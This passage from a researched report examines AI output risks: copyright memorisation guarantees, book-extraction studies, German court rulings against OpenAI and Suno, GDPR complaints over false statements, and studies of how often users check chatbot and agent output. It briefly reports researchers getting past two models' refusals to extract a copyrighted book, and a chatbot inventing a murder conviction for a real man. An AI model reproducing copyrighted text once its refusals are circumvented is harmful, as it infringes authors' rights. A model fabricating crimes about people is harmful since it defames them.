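The smaller figures add up to 50.01%, so rescaling roughly doubles them. No reply ends up more than twice as likely as it was under either model, which makes $k$ about 1 for this prompt. In general, $k$ is at most $-\log_2$ of that total, so the guarantee is strong where the two models mostly agree.

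### Where the guarantee fails

The construction can fail completely if one model has memorised the verse so strongly that it always outputs it. Suppose Model 1 gives the verse 100% for this prompt. The smaller figure is 0.01% for the verse and zero for everything else, so after rescaling the combined model outputs the verse every time. The theorem still holds, but $k$ rises to 13.3 and the bound to 100%. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that this can happen even when the prompt contains a work's ideas but none of its wording.

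Keeping $k$ small for every prompt isn't enough either, because the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Each reply may leak up to $k$ bits of the training data, and Cohen constructed a model that satisfies the definition but lets a user recover the entire dataset with enough prompts. Both of Cohen's models are artificial, but Cohen also describes an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image model by using a picture's original caption as the prompt. The chance of a copy was 0.40% on a single attempt and 13.64% when the attacker tried repeatedly and kept the closest result. Their version of the protection differed from the published one, so the test isn't conclusive.

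The legal objections would remain even if the mathematics were fixed. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that near access-freeness is stricter than copyright law in some ways and more lenient in others. It suppresses lawful borrowing, such as the rap group 2 Live Crew's "Pretty Woman", which took much from Roy Orbison's song and which the Supreme Court accepted as fair use. A model that had never seen the original would almost never write that parody, so a near access-free model couldn't either. Near access-freeness is also too lenient, because other works can contain the same protected expression. A model trained on Warhol's portraits but not on Goldsmith's photograph might count as safe for the photograph, yet it could reproduce her expression from the portraits.

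Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that giving the safe model for Orbison's song access to the song, and having it learn only the permitted kinds of borrowing, doesn't solve the problem. The parody must also be reasonably likely under the safe models for all the other protected works, and it won't be if those models don't draw on Orbison's song.

Vyas and colleagues had deliberately left out fair use, since it depends on the application, and they regarded the result as a more cautious test. Cohen agrees with the legal analysis but thinks it argues against a proposal nobody has made, to replace copyright law with a formula. Cohen wants a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement, so the test can be stricter than the law but not more lenient.

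Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raised a stronger objection, that someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen quotes this objection and accepts it. If a near access-free model produces a copy, its owner has no special defence, so the definition is useful only to the extent that it makes copies rare.

### Protecting the blameless user

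Cohen instead proposes a guarantee that protects users who do nothing to cause copying. Anyone can make a chatbot copy a poem by pasting it into the prompt, and that copying is the user's fault. Cohen calls a user blameless, at level $\beta$, if the chance that she would copy a protected work is at most $\beta$ when she uses a model trained without it. This imaginary setting is called a "clean room", after the practice of having engineers design a compatible product without seeing the original.

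The guarantee has two further requirements. The developer must use differentially private training, which adds randomness so that removing any one item from the data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon}$. The dataset must also be "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it draws on any given protected work. If the data give access to $N$ protected works, then in the simplest case

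$$\text{chance of copying} \;\le\; (e^{\varepsilon}N + 1)\,\beta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20,000 works, a user who wants the risk to be below one in a thousand can copy by accident at most once in about 54 million clean-room attempts. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person can achieve a rate between one in a million and one in a billion, but admits having no good argument for this. Neither the user nor anyone else can check whether she is blameless.

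The data are also a problem. Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and one large enough to pretrain a leading model "hopeless". The approach is therefore practical only for specialised models, perhaps ones that a company fine-tunes (trains further) on a small licensed collection. Even then, the guarantee covers only that collection, not what the underlying model had already memorised.

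### How much text models reproduce

Current chatbots do not guarantee that their output is lawful, and some have memorised whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. In August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got past their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book, and GPT-4.1 4.0%. These percentages count only long passages that match the book almost word for word.

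*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial models on eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. They were trying to obtain copies, so their results don't show how often an ordinary user receives one by accident. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books and also found that memorisation varied greatly by model and book.

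Some higher figures are disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models fine-tuned on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book outside the fine-tuning data when prompted with detailed plot summaries of short excerpts. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers that measure invalid. It counts any match of five consecutive words, while the usual minimum for showing memorisation is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers also collected 100 replies for each excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book, and the summaries often contained phrases from the original. They ran no control to measure how many matches would occur without memorisation.

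Given those objections, the 85–90% figure shouldn't be used as a measure of memorisation. Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, does accept the longest passages as genuine reproduction, and in some books these run to hundreds of words. But Cooper adds that even this doesn't show that readers could use the output in place of the book, which is a separate question in copyright law.

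### What courts have said about reproduced text

In the first US decisions on training with books, the judges had little reproduced text to consider. They found in the authors' cases against Anthropic (*Bartz*) and Meta (*Kadrey*) that training can be fair use, within limits. As Ahmed and colleagues note, both judges also said that the authors had brought no compelling evidence of copies in the models' output.

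GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Germany over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, sometimes with small changes. GEMA had obtained them with plain requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in the model and by delivering them to users. The court rejected the defence that ChatGPT only strings together likely words (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance (PwC, *LG München*). The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and to pay damages.

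The Munich court held OpenAI liable for the output because the company controls the process, but added that control can pass to a user who "provokes" an infringing reply. Simply asking for a chorus does not count as provocation, but it is unclear what would. Because GEMA sued only OpenAI, the court didn't have to decide what a user owes after republishing the lyrics. An appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

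On that day the Munich Regional Court again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno and over six songs. That judgment isn't final either. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, in the model, in offering the model to the public, and in the outputs. The ruling contradicts an English one, in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, on whether a model contains copies of its training data, so a developer can face different answers about the same model in Munich and London.

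### Why users rarely spot a copy

Someone who asks for the chorus of "Atemlos" knows whose words she is getting. Copying is harder to recognize when a designer asks for "a cheerful poster about recycling" and receives a near copy of an illustration she has never seen. A search engine would have shown her the picture's source, but Vyas and colleagues point out that a generative model keeps no record of the sources behind an output.

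She could search the web for matching images, or for a distinctive sentence if the output were text. A search may reveal an exact copy of something online, but it is much less likely to find a work that the output closely imitates, and it can't find one that isn't on the open web. The lyrics in GEMA's case were not freely available there with the owners' consent. If she finds a similar picture, she still has to judge whether the similarity is substantial. One American federal appeals court's test is whether an ordinary audience would find the "total concept and feel" of the two works alike. She also needs to know whether the older picture is still in copyright and who may license it.

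The designer may be liable even if she didn't know she was copying, since courts generally impose liability for infringement on unknowing copiers too. Copyright allows two people to create similar works independently, but she used a model that may have been trained on the original, and Cohen treats this as access to it. Cohen thinks holding users liable may be unjust where they have no practical way to detect the copying, and suggests that the developer should pay whenever the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could determine whether it did by examining the data, without reconstructing what the user did.

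### Copyright indemnities

Vendors have dealt with part of this problem by offering indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover a customer's losses if someone else sues. Microsoft protects Copilot customers against copyright claims if they use the product properly, and other companies have followed, according to Communications of the ACM's *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* Corporate licences tend to offer more protection than free tools, so a person using a free chatbot may have none. Vendors may also change their terms without notice.

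The exclusions matter as much as the promise of indemnity. OpenAI's service terms, as Cohen quotes them from June 2025, offered no indemnity if the customer had modified the output or combined it with another company's products, or if she had no right to use the material she put in. If the designer crops the poster and adds a slogan in Photoshop, she has arguably both modified the output and combined it with another company's product. The terms also excluded customers who knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, and those who had switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters. The "should have known" exclusion means that customers still have to check the output, even though checking for infringement rarely works.

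Cohen calls the exclusions sensible but warns that applying them could require a complex forensic reconstruction of how the customer made the final work. The customer would face this just when she needs the money. An indemnity also can't undo a court order to withdraw the poster, and copyright cover doesn't extend to other claims, such as one over a defective product built with AI-written code.

### False statements about people

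A false statement can be unlawful in itself under data protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose for which they are used, and people can demand a correction. These duties are separate from defamation law.

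The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two prominent complaints against OpenAI on this ground. The first, filed with the Austrian regulator in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. A date of birth is the kind of arbitrary fact on which Kalai and colleagues' theorem predicts errors. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, or block it without also blocking everything else about the person.

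The second complaint, to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The crime was invented, but the reply included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, noyb reported, ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. But noyb objected that the false data might still be in the model.

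Regulators have insisted on the accuracy principle without saying how accurate a chatbot must be. Italy's regulator temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, partly because ChatGPT's answers about people were not always accurate. It lifted the order a month later, after OpenAI gave people a way to request the erasure of inaccurate information. OpenAI said at the time that correcting such errors was technically impossible. In May 2024 a task force of the EU's data protection authorities accepted that the way ChatGPT works can produce invented statements, but noted that users are likely to take its output about people as fact. The task force concluded that warning users that the output is unreliable helps with the separate duty of transparency but does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

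In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection under the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, said that how accurate a generative model's output must be depends on what the model is used for. A model that helps game designers invent storylines need not be accurate, but one that summarises customers' complaints must be. A general chatbot can be used for both, so its developer can't tell in advance which standard a given answer will have to meet.

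## How much checking does an output need, and how much does it get?

Someone who asks a chatbot for ten goldfish names loses nothing if three of them are bad. The tenant who asks about her notice period can lose a month's rent. Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities: the chance that the output is wrong ($q$), the chance that the check would find the error ($d$), the loss that finding it would avoid ($L$), and the cost of the check, which is mostly time ($c$). A check pays when

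$$q \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong, and that checking an answer takes $3 worth of someone's time and catches 80% of errors. A check then has a 0.8% chance of catching an error, so it is worthwhile only if an undetected error would cost more than $375. If the model is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the threshold rises to $3,750. As models improve, people therefore have good reason to check fewer answers, though any errors in the unchecked answers will go undetected.

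A more accurate model can lead to more undetected errors if it makes checking no longer worthwhile. Say an office uses 10,000 answers a year and each undetected error costs it $1,000. At an error rate of 1%, it should check every answer, which catches 80 of the 100 errors and lets 20 through. Then it switches to a model with an error rate of 0.3%. Checking now pays only if an undetected error costs more than $1,250, so the office stops, and all 30 errors get through. The office is still right to stop, and its yearly cost falls from $50,000 ($30,000 for checks and $20,000 for errors) to $30,000. But if the errors hurt its customers instead, the customers are worse off.

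Checking is clearly worthwhile for the tenant. If a month's rent of £1,200 is at stake, and looking up the rule on Shelter's website takes £3 worth of her time and would reveal an error 95% of the time, she should check unless the chance of error is below about one in 380. Curran and colleagues found major errors in 36% of the legal answers they tested. Even if models had become a hundred times more reliable since then, it would still be worth looking up the rule.

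The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. A person may consult the wrong page and reject a correct answer, and that loss should count against checking. A bigger problem is that users don't know $q$ for their own question and have to guess. Someone who guesses badly will misjudge which answers to check, even if she applies the rule perfectly.

### Errors add up

A long answer can be unreliable even if each statement in it is very reliable. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is

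$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

If each claim is right 99% of the time, an answer with 100 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. For a 20-claim answer to be entirely right 99% of the time, each claim must be right 99.95% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent. If several claims rest on the same outdated source, their errors cluster, so fewer answers contain an error, but those that do contain several.

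At $3 a claim, checking all 20 costs $60, and few people will spend that on every answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) cite research which found that 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contained claims worth checking, and they conclude that nobody can realistically verify everything. It makes sense to start with the most consequential claims. In the tenant's case these are the length of the notice and the day it must end, while a mistake in the year of the Act would do her no harm.

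### Cheap checks and costly ones

Checking an output can take a tiny fraction of the effort of doing the work, or just as much. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use a maze as their example of an easy check. Finding a way through a large maze can mean trying every turning, but if an AI system draws its proposed path on the maze, a person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes exponentially long but confirming one is quick.

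A small change to the question removes most of this advantage. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest. Its path shows that the exit can be reached, but to know that the other two are farther away, the person has to solve the maze for those as well. Fok and Weld predict that the drawn path wouldn't help here unless the AI also drew the shortest paths to the other exits. Even then, the person would have to trust that those paths were the shortest. Even in the original task, a path that crosses a wall is wrong, but it doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

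Requests to chatbots vary in the same way. A reader can check a quotation in under a minute by opening the linked page and searching for the words. To check that a summary of an 80-page contract omits nothing important, she has to read the contract, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Some outputs, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, can't be checked by the time the decision is due. Discovering that the AI's reasoning is bad doesn't save much work, because its answer may still be right, and the person has to solve the problem from scratch to find out.

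Fok and Weld collected results for 29 tasks in which an AI explained its advice. Only five tasks had explanations that clearly helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone, and these were also the only five whose explanations let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted published studies whose results were already known, so this match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

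*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether people respond to how much effort a check takes. Across five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. When it was wrong, the path it proposed went through a wall.

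Showing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information, but people had to trace them step by step, and the directions worked no better than no explanation. In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

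People also took more care when the stakes were higher. In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on hard mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. In the last experiment, participants put a higher money value on the AI's explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

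Earlier researchers had often treated overreliance as a fixed human bias. These results suggest that it is partly a choice, and that people check more when $c$ falls or $L$ rises, as they should under the rule. But a maze is about the most favourable case, because anyone can recognise a wall. A tenant looking at the old text of section 5 has no such signal that something is wrong.

### What people say they do

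Most users say they check, at least some of the time. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models online, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of these, 38% said they always verify the information, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide based on the likely consequences of an error. One person listed three considerations: how much harm a wrong answer would do, whether they knew enough to judge it, and how illogical it sounded. The first is $L$. The last is a guess at $q$, but a poor one, because false answers usually sound logical.

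The 38% is probably too high. Some people who said they always verify also admitted accepting the chatbot's summaries uncritically. The survey had shown participants an example of a hallucination, and a few wrote that it immediately shook their trust. The example may therefore have made people more inclined to present themselves as careful.

Larger surveys suggest that users check less. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. These results can be consistent with the 89% who check always or selectively, because someone who checks selectively relies on unchecked output the rest of the time and can truthfully give either answer.

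In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), 67.3% of 153 respondents agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it." 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. Most respondents were students, many of them in computing or engineering, and nine in ten used a chatbot at least weekly, so they may be unusually aware of chatbots' faults.

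Pyae's main result is that people who trusted chatbots more did not report checking less (the correlation was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). A person can trust a chatbot and still check its output routinely. However, Pyae measured trust and checking with a single question each, which makes a weak link hard to detect. Excluding five people who had given the same response to every item changed the correlation to −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.04. The data therefore rule out a strong link but not a modest one.

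### What people do when researchers can see their browser

Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages 199 participants opened while answering six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests, plants and animals. Beside each question was an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, in random order, and was free to search the web or use other AI tools.

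Checking was largely a matter of habit. Of the participants, 82 (41%) opened at least one web page other than an AI tool on every one of the six questions, while 63 (32%) never opened one. Differences between people, rather than between questions, explained nearly all the variation in checking. This is consistent with the maze experiments, because the six questions carried the same reward and took similar effort to look up. The rule would therefore predict that checking varied between questions only with how likely people thought an error was, and participants did turn to ordinary web pages more often when they believed a question was hard for the chatbot.

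Their guesses were poor, however. People did a fair amount of checking, but they were no more likely to open another page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

In this study, unlike Pyae's, trust made a large difference. People with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open other pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The browser records are the better evidence of what people actually do. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, when some participants had already noticed a chatbot error, so part of the link may exist because checking lowered trust.

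The same attitude helped or hurt depending on whether the chatbot was right. Each figure in the table is the factor by which the odds of a correct final answer change when a person scores one standard deviation higher on a measure, with the other measures held constant. A figure of 1 means no change, and "unclear" marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
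|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Belief that the question is hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge of AI terms | 0.9 (unclear) | 1.5 |
| Number of other AI sources opened | 1.7 | 1.1 (unclear) |
| Number of other web pages opened | 0.9 (unclear) | 1.1 (unclear) |

Doubting the chatbot protected people from its errors but also led them to reject correct answers (underreliance). Familiarity with a topic made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether or not they were right. Half the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than participants who saw the same answers in neutral wording, although they checked no less.

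Across all the questions, people who opened more AI sources gave more correct answers, and Yazan and colleagues suggest other AI tools as an alternative way to verify answers. But opening other AI sources significantly predicted accuracy only when the chatbot was already right. When it was wrong, which is when a check matters, the effect was small and may be zero. This may be because AI tools make the same mistakes. The researchers had picked questions that chatbots and AI search summaries tend to get wrong because websites conflict. For instance, in 2001, bottlenose dolphins became the first animals other than primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, but a later study of elephants became more famous.

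Another analysis also counts against the suggestion. People who used other AI tools more overall were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Their greater accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of people they are rather than to consulting several tools.

How much people check at home is harder to say. By the cost rule, these participants checked more than the money justified. The reward for a correct answer was £0.10 and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so even a perfect check was worth only 5p on average, about 14 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. But participants knew the extension was recording them, every question came with a search button, and most people who started the survey quit when they learned they would have to install the extension. The study therefore probably saw more checking than ordinary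 use does.

People may check less when they have a chatbot, though this causes harm only if the unchecked answers are wrong. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who had AI help with medical questions consulted other sources less than people without it, and gave fewer correct answers. They also cite a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people using ChatGPT for a search task visited fewer websites than people using Google, but did no worse.

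### Do people open the sources a chatbot cites?

In the browser study, participants almost never opened the sources the chatbot cited. The chatbot had instructions to link to its sources, and the researchers made sure that the links in its first answers worked. Those links accounted for only 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools, or roughly 20 of about 2,000. People who wanted to check used a search engine instead. Searching can be a better way to check whether a claim is true, because it may turn up independent evidence, but it doesn't show whether the cited page supports the claim.

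Chatbots often give users no link to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined two large collections of real conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to give to researchers. It covered 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user then replied to it. The chatbot's answer contained a written-out web address in 1.33% of cases and appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority in 31.9%. In a small test, the software that detected such appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time. Correcting for this would lower the ratio of appeals to web addresses from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The collections may also have lost some links that users saw on their screens.

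Biswas and Lin also used a language model to classify the replies. In 28.7% of cases, the user either questioned the answer, for instance by requesting a source or asking "Are you sure?", or disputed it. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt. A person who reviewed 200 replies in each of the two categories agreed with the model about nine times in ten, but nobody measured how many replies expressing doubt the model missed.

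The share of answers that people check could be higher or lower than 28.7%. That figure includes cases where the user asks the chatbot whether it is sure, which isn't checking in the sense used here. A user who looked the answer up elsewhere, found it correct and carried on would count as accepting it. The last answer in each conversation is excluded because it has no reply, though it may be the one the user acted on.

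The conversations support the finding that checking is uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users expressed doubt or disagreement in more than 70% of exchanges. Such conversations were more common when people had started with a technical problem (14%) or a search for information (12%) than with a writing task (5%). This fits the rule that people check more when checking takes less effort, since someone whose program still crashes learns of the error without any extra work. But the researchers didn't assess whether the answers were right, so the difference could equally reflect more errors in technical answers.

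### Approving an agent's requests

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. The user may have to decide on an action before the agent takes it, because a later check may be useless if the agent has already deleted something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before such actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

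The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex, but it had an interest in that interpretation, since it published the figure to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. Its other figures make reflexive approval more plausible. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command, and about half of those who use the tool from the command line had written rules to approve some commands automatically. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that users still see.

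The same people are far more critical of plans. When Claude Code describes what it intends to do and asks for approval, users reject 39% of its proposals. Some of these plans were presumably sound but not what the user wanted, so the figure isn't an error rate, but it does show that people will read a plan and refuse it. The cost rule may explain why they check plans more carefully. A plan comes up once, covers many steps, and is written in ordinary language. Permission requests can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for routine commands. Studying 200 of them for ten seconds each would take more than half an hour, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands.

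With experience, users move from approving steps to watching the work. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. In the longest sessions, the agent worked for more than forty minutes without a break. Interrupting takes much less time than approving every command, and it lets people save their attention for moments that look unusual. However, it works only if they are watching and can see the mistake before it does damage.

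## Do people catch the errors in outputs they review?

People who review AI output miss many of its errors, even when researchers have asked them to look and the evidence is on the screen. Most of what we know comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in an output to see whether people catch them. In the main experiments, people accepted from about a fifth to about four-fifths of the planted errors, depending on the task and the kind of error.

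### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to AI could open a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, each with a short explanation.

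In the first of three preregistered experiments, 359 people solved puzzles in a university laboratory, some with access to a chatbot and some without. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The averages for the group with access include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot. When they did open it, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

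The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, and the 14-point loss is the better measure of the harm. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer counts as having followed it. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of these mistakes would have happened anyway. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender" and count every acceptance of a wrong answer as an instance, but an answer doesn't show how much thought went into it.

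Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, with average confidence of 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it. Participants with the chatbot solved only about 51% of the puzzles overall, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people working alone. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

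In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Even with the time limit, people who got correct advice were therefore much more accurate than people who had no advice and no limit.

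The third experiment, with 450 people, is the most encouraging. Shaw and Nave paid about half the participants $0.20 for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants accepted 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. The tenant with the wrong notice period, for example, would learn of her mistake only when the landlord rejected her notice.

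### Errors with the evidence on the screen

Participants in the puzzle experiments could check the chatbot's answer only against their own reasoning. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against evidence. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a claim, supposedly from an AI, such as that the firm's indirect emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes. The participant marked the claim right or wrong. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and modelled the mistakes on those that language models had made in earlier work.

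Participants correctly judged about two-thirds of the seven claims that counted towards the score. That is a weak result, because four of the claims were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven without reading them would have scored 57%.

People caught fewer errors when they had to apply rules to see them. They caught 82% of errors in which the figure had a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or emissions category. When the figure appeared in the table but broke one of the rules for what counts, they caught only 31%, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The tenant's "four weeks" is a similar error because it matches the old text of the Act. Difficulty with the rules also led participants to reject correct claims. Only 21% accepted a correct claim about BlackBerry that required them to know the difference between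 two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

Participants spent about as long on wrong claims (54 seconds) as on right ones (55), so errors didn't generally slow them down. Whether the supposed AI's first three claims were all right or all wrong, participants judged the next seven about equally well.

Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, but this had no clear effect either. A higher reward did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because a wall is easier to spot than a broken accounting rule. Beck and colleagues also suggest that their participants were already doing their best, or thought the bonus was out of reach.

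Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a claim. They rejected fewer claims than the other half and accepted more of the wrong ones, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer right claims, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%).

People with a less favourable view of AI did better on this test, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong claims. Beck and colleagues conclude that it matters who does the reviewing. It probably does, but the test favoured sceptics. It contained more wrong claims than right ones, so a general readiness to reject claims would improve a person's score. If only one claim in twenty were wrong, the same readiness would mostly lead people to reject correct ones. Also, fewer than half of the participants had completed the survey of attitudes.

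Reviewers of computer code have similar trouble. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect, an error in work that looked fine. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks. Confirming that a program runs, for example, won't reveal a fault that appears only with unusual input. Others never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw that evidence but misread it.

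Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who read through a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. With a redesigned display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Reviewers looked at the output in both cases, but looking was not enough, which limits what telling users to check can achieve.

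### Do expertise and training protect people?

Experience helps somewhat in catching errors. The best-known evidence on experience predates most work on chatbots. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard scale, with a suggested rating for each. The researchers had made up the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

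| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, but still misread more than half of those cases. The gap between the two columns reflects both the harm of wrong suggestions and the help of correct ones, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have without any suggestions.

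A later eye-tracking study does make that comparison, for cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without the AI's prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, they typically found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study had very few readers, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it is direct evidence that readers make the same kind of omission error as pilots who miss a problem when an alert fails to sound.

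People also miss errors in advice they believe comes from a human. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as either an AI's or a human expert's. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent under both labels.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the main test with a chatbot, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference works. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary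 in NEJM Clinician.

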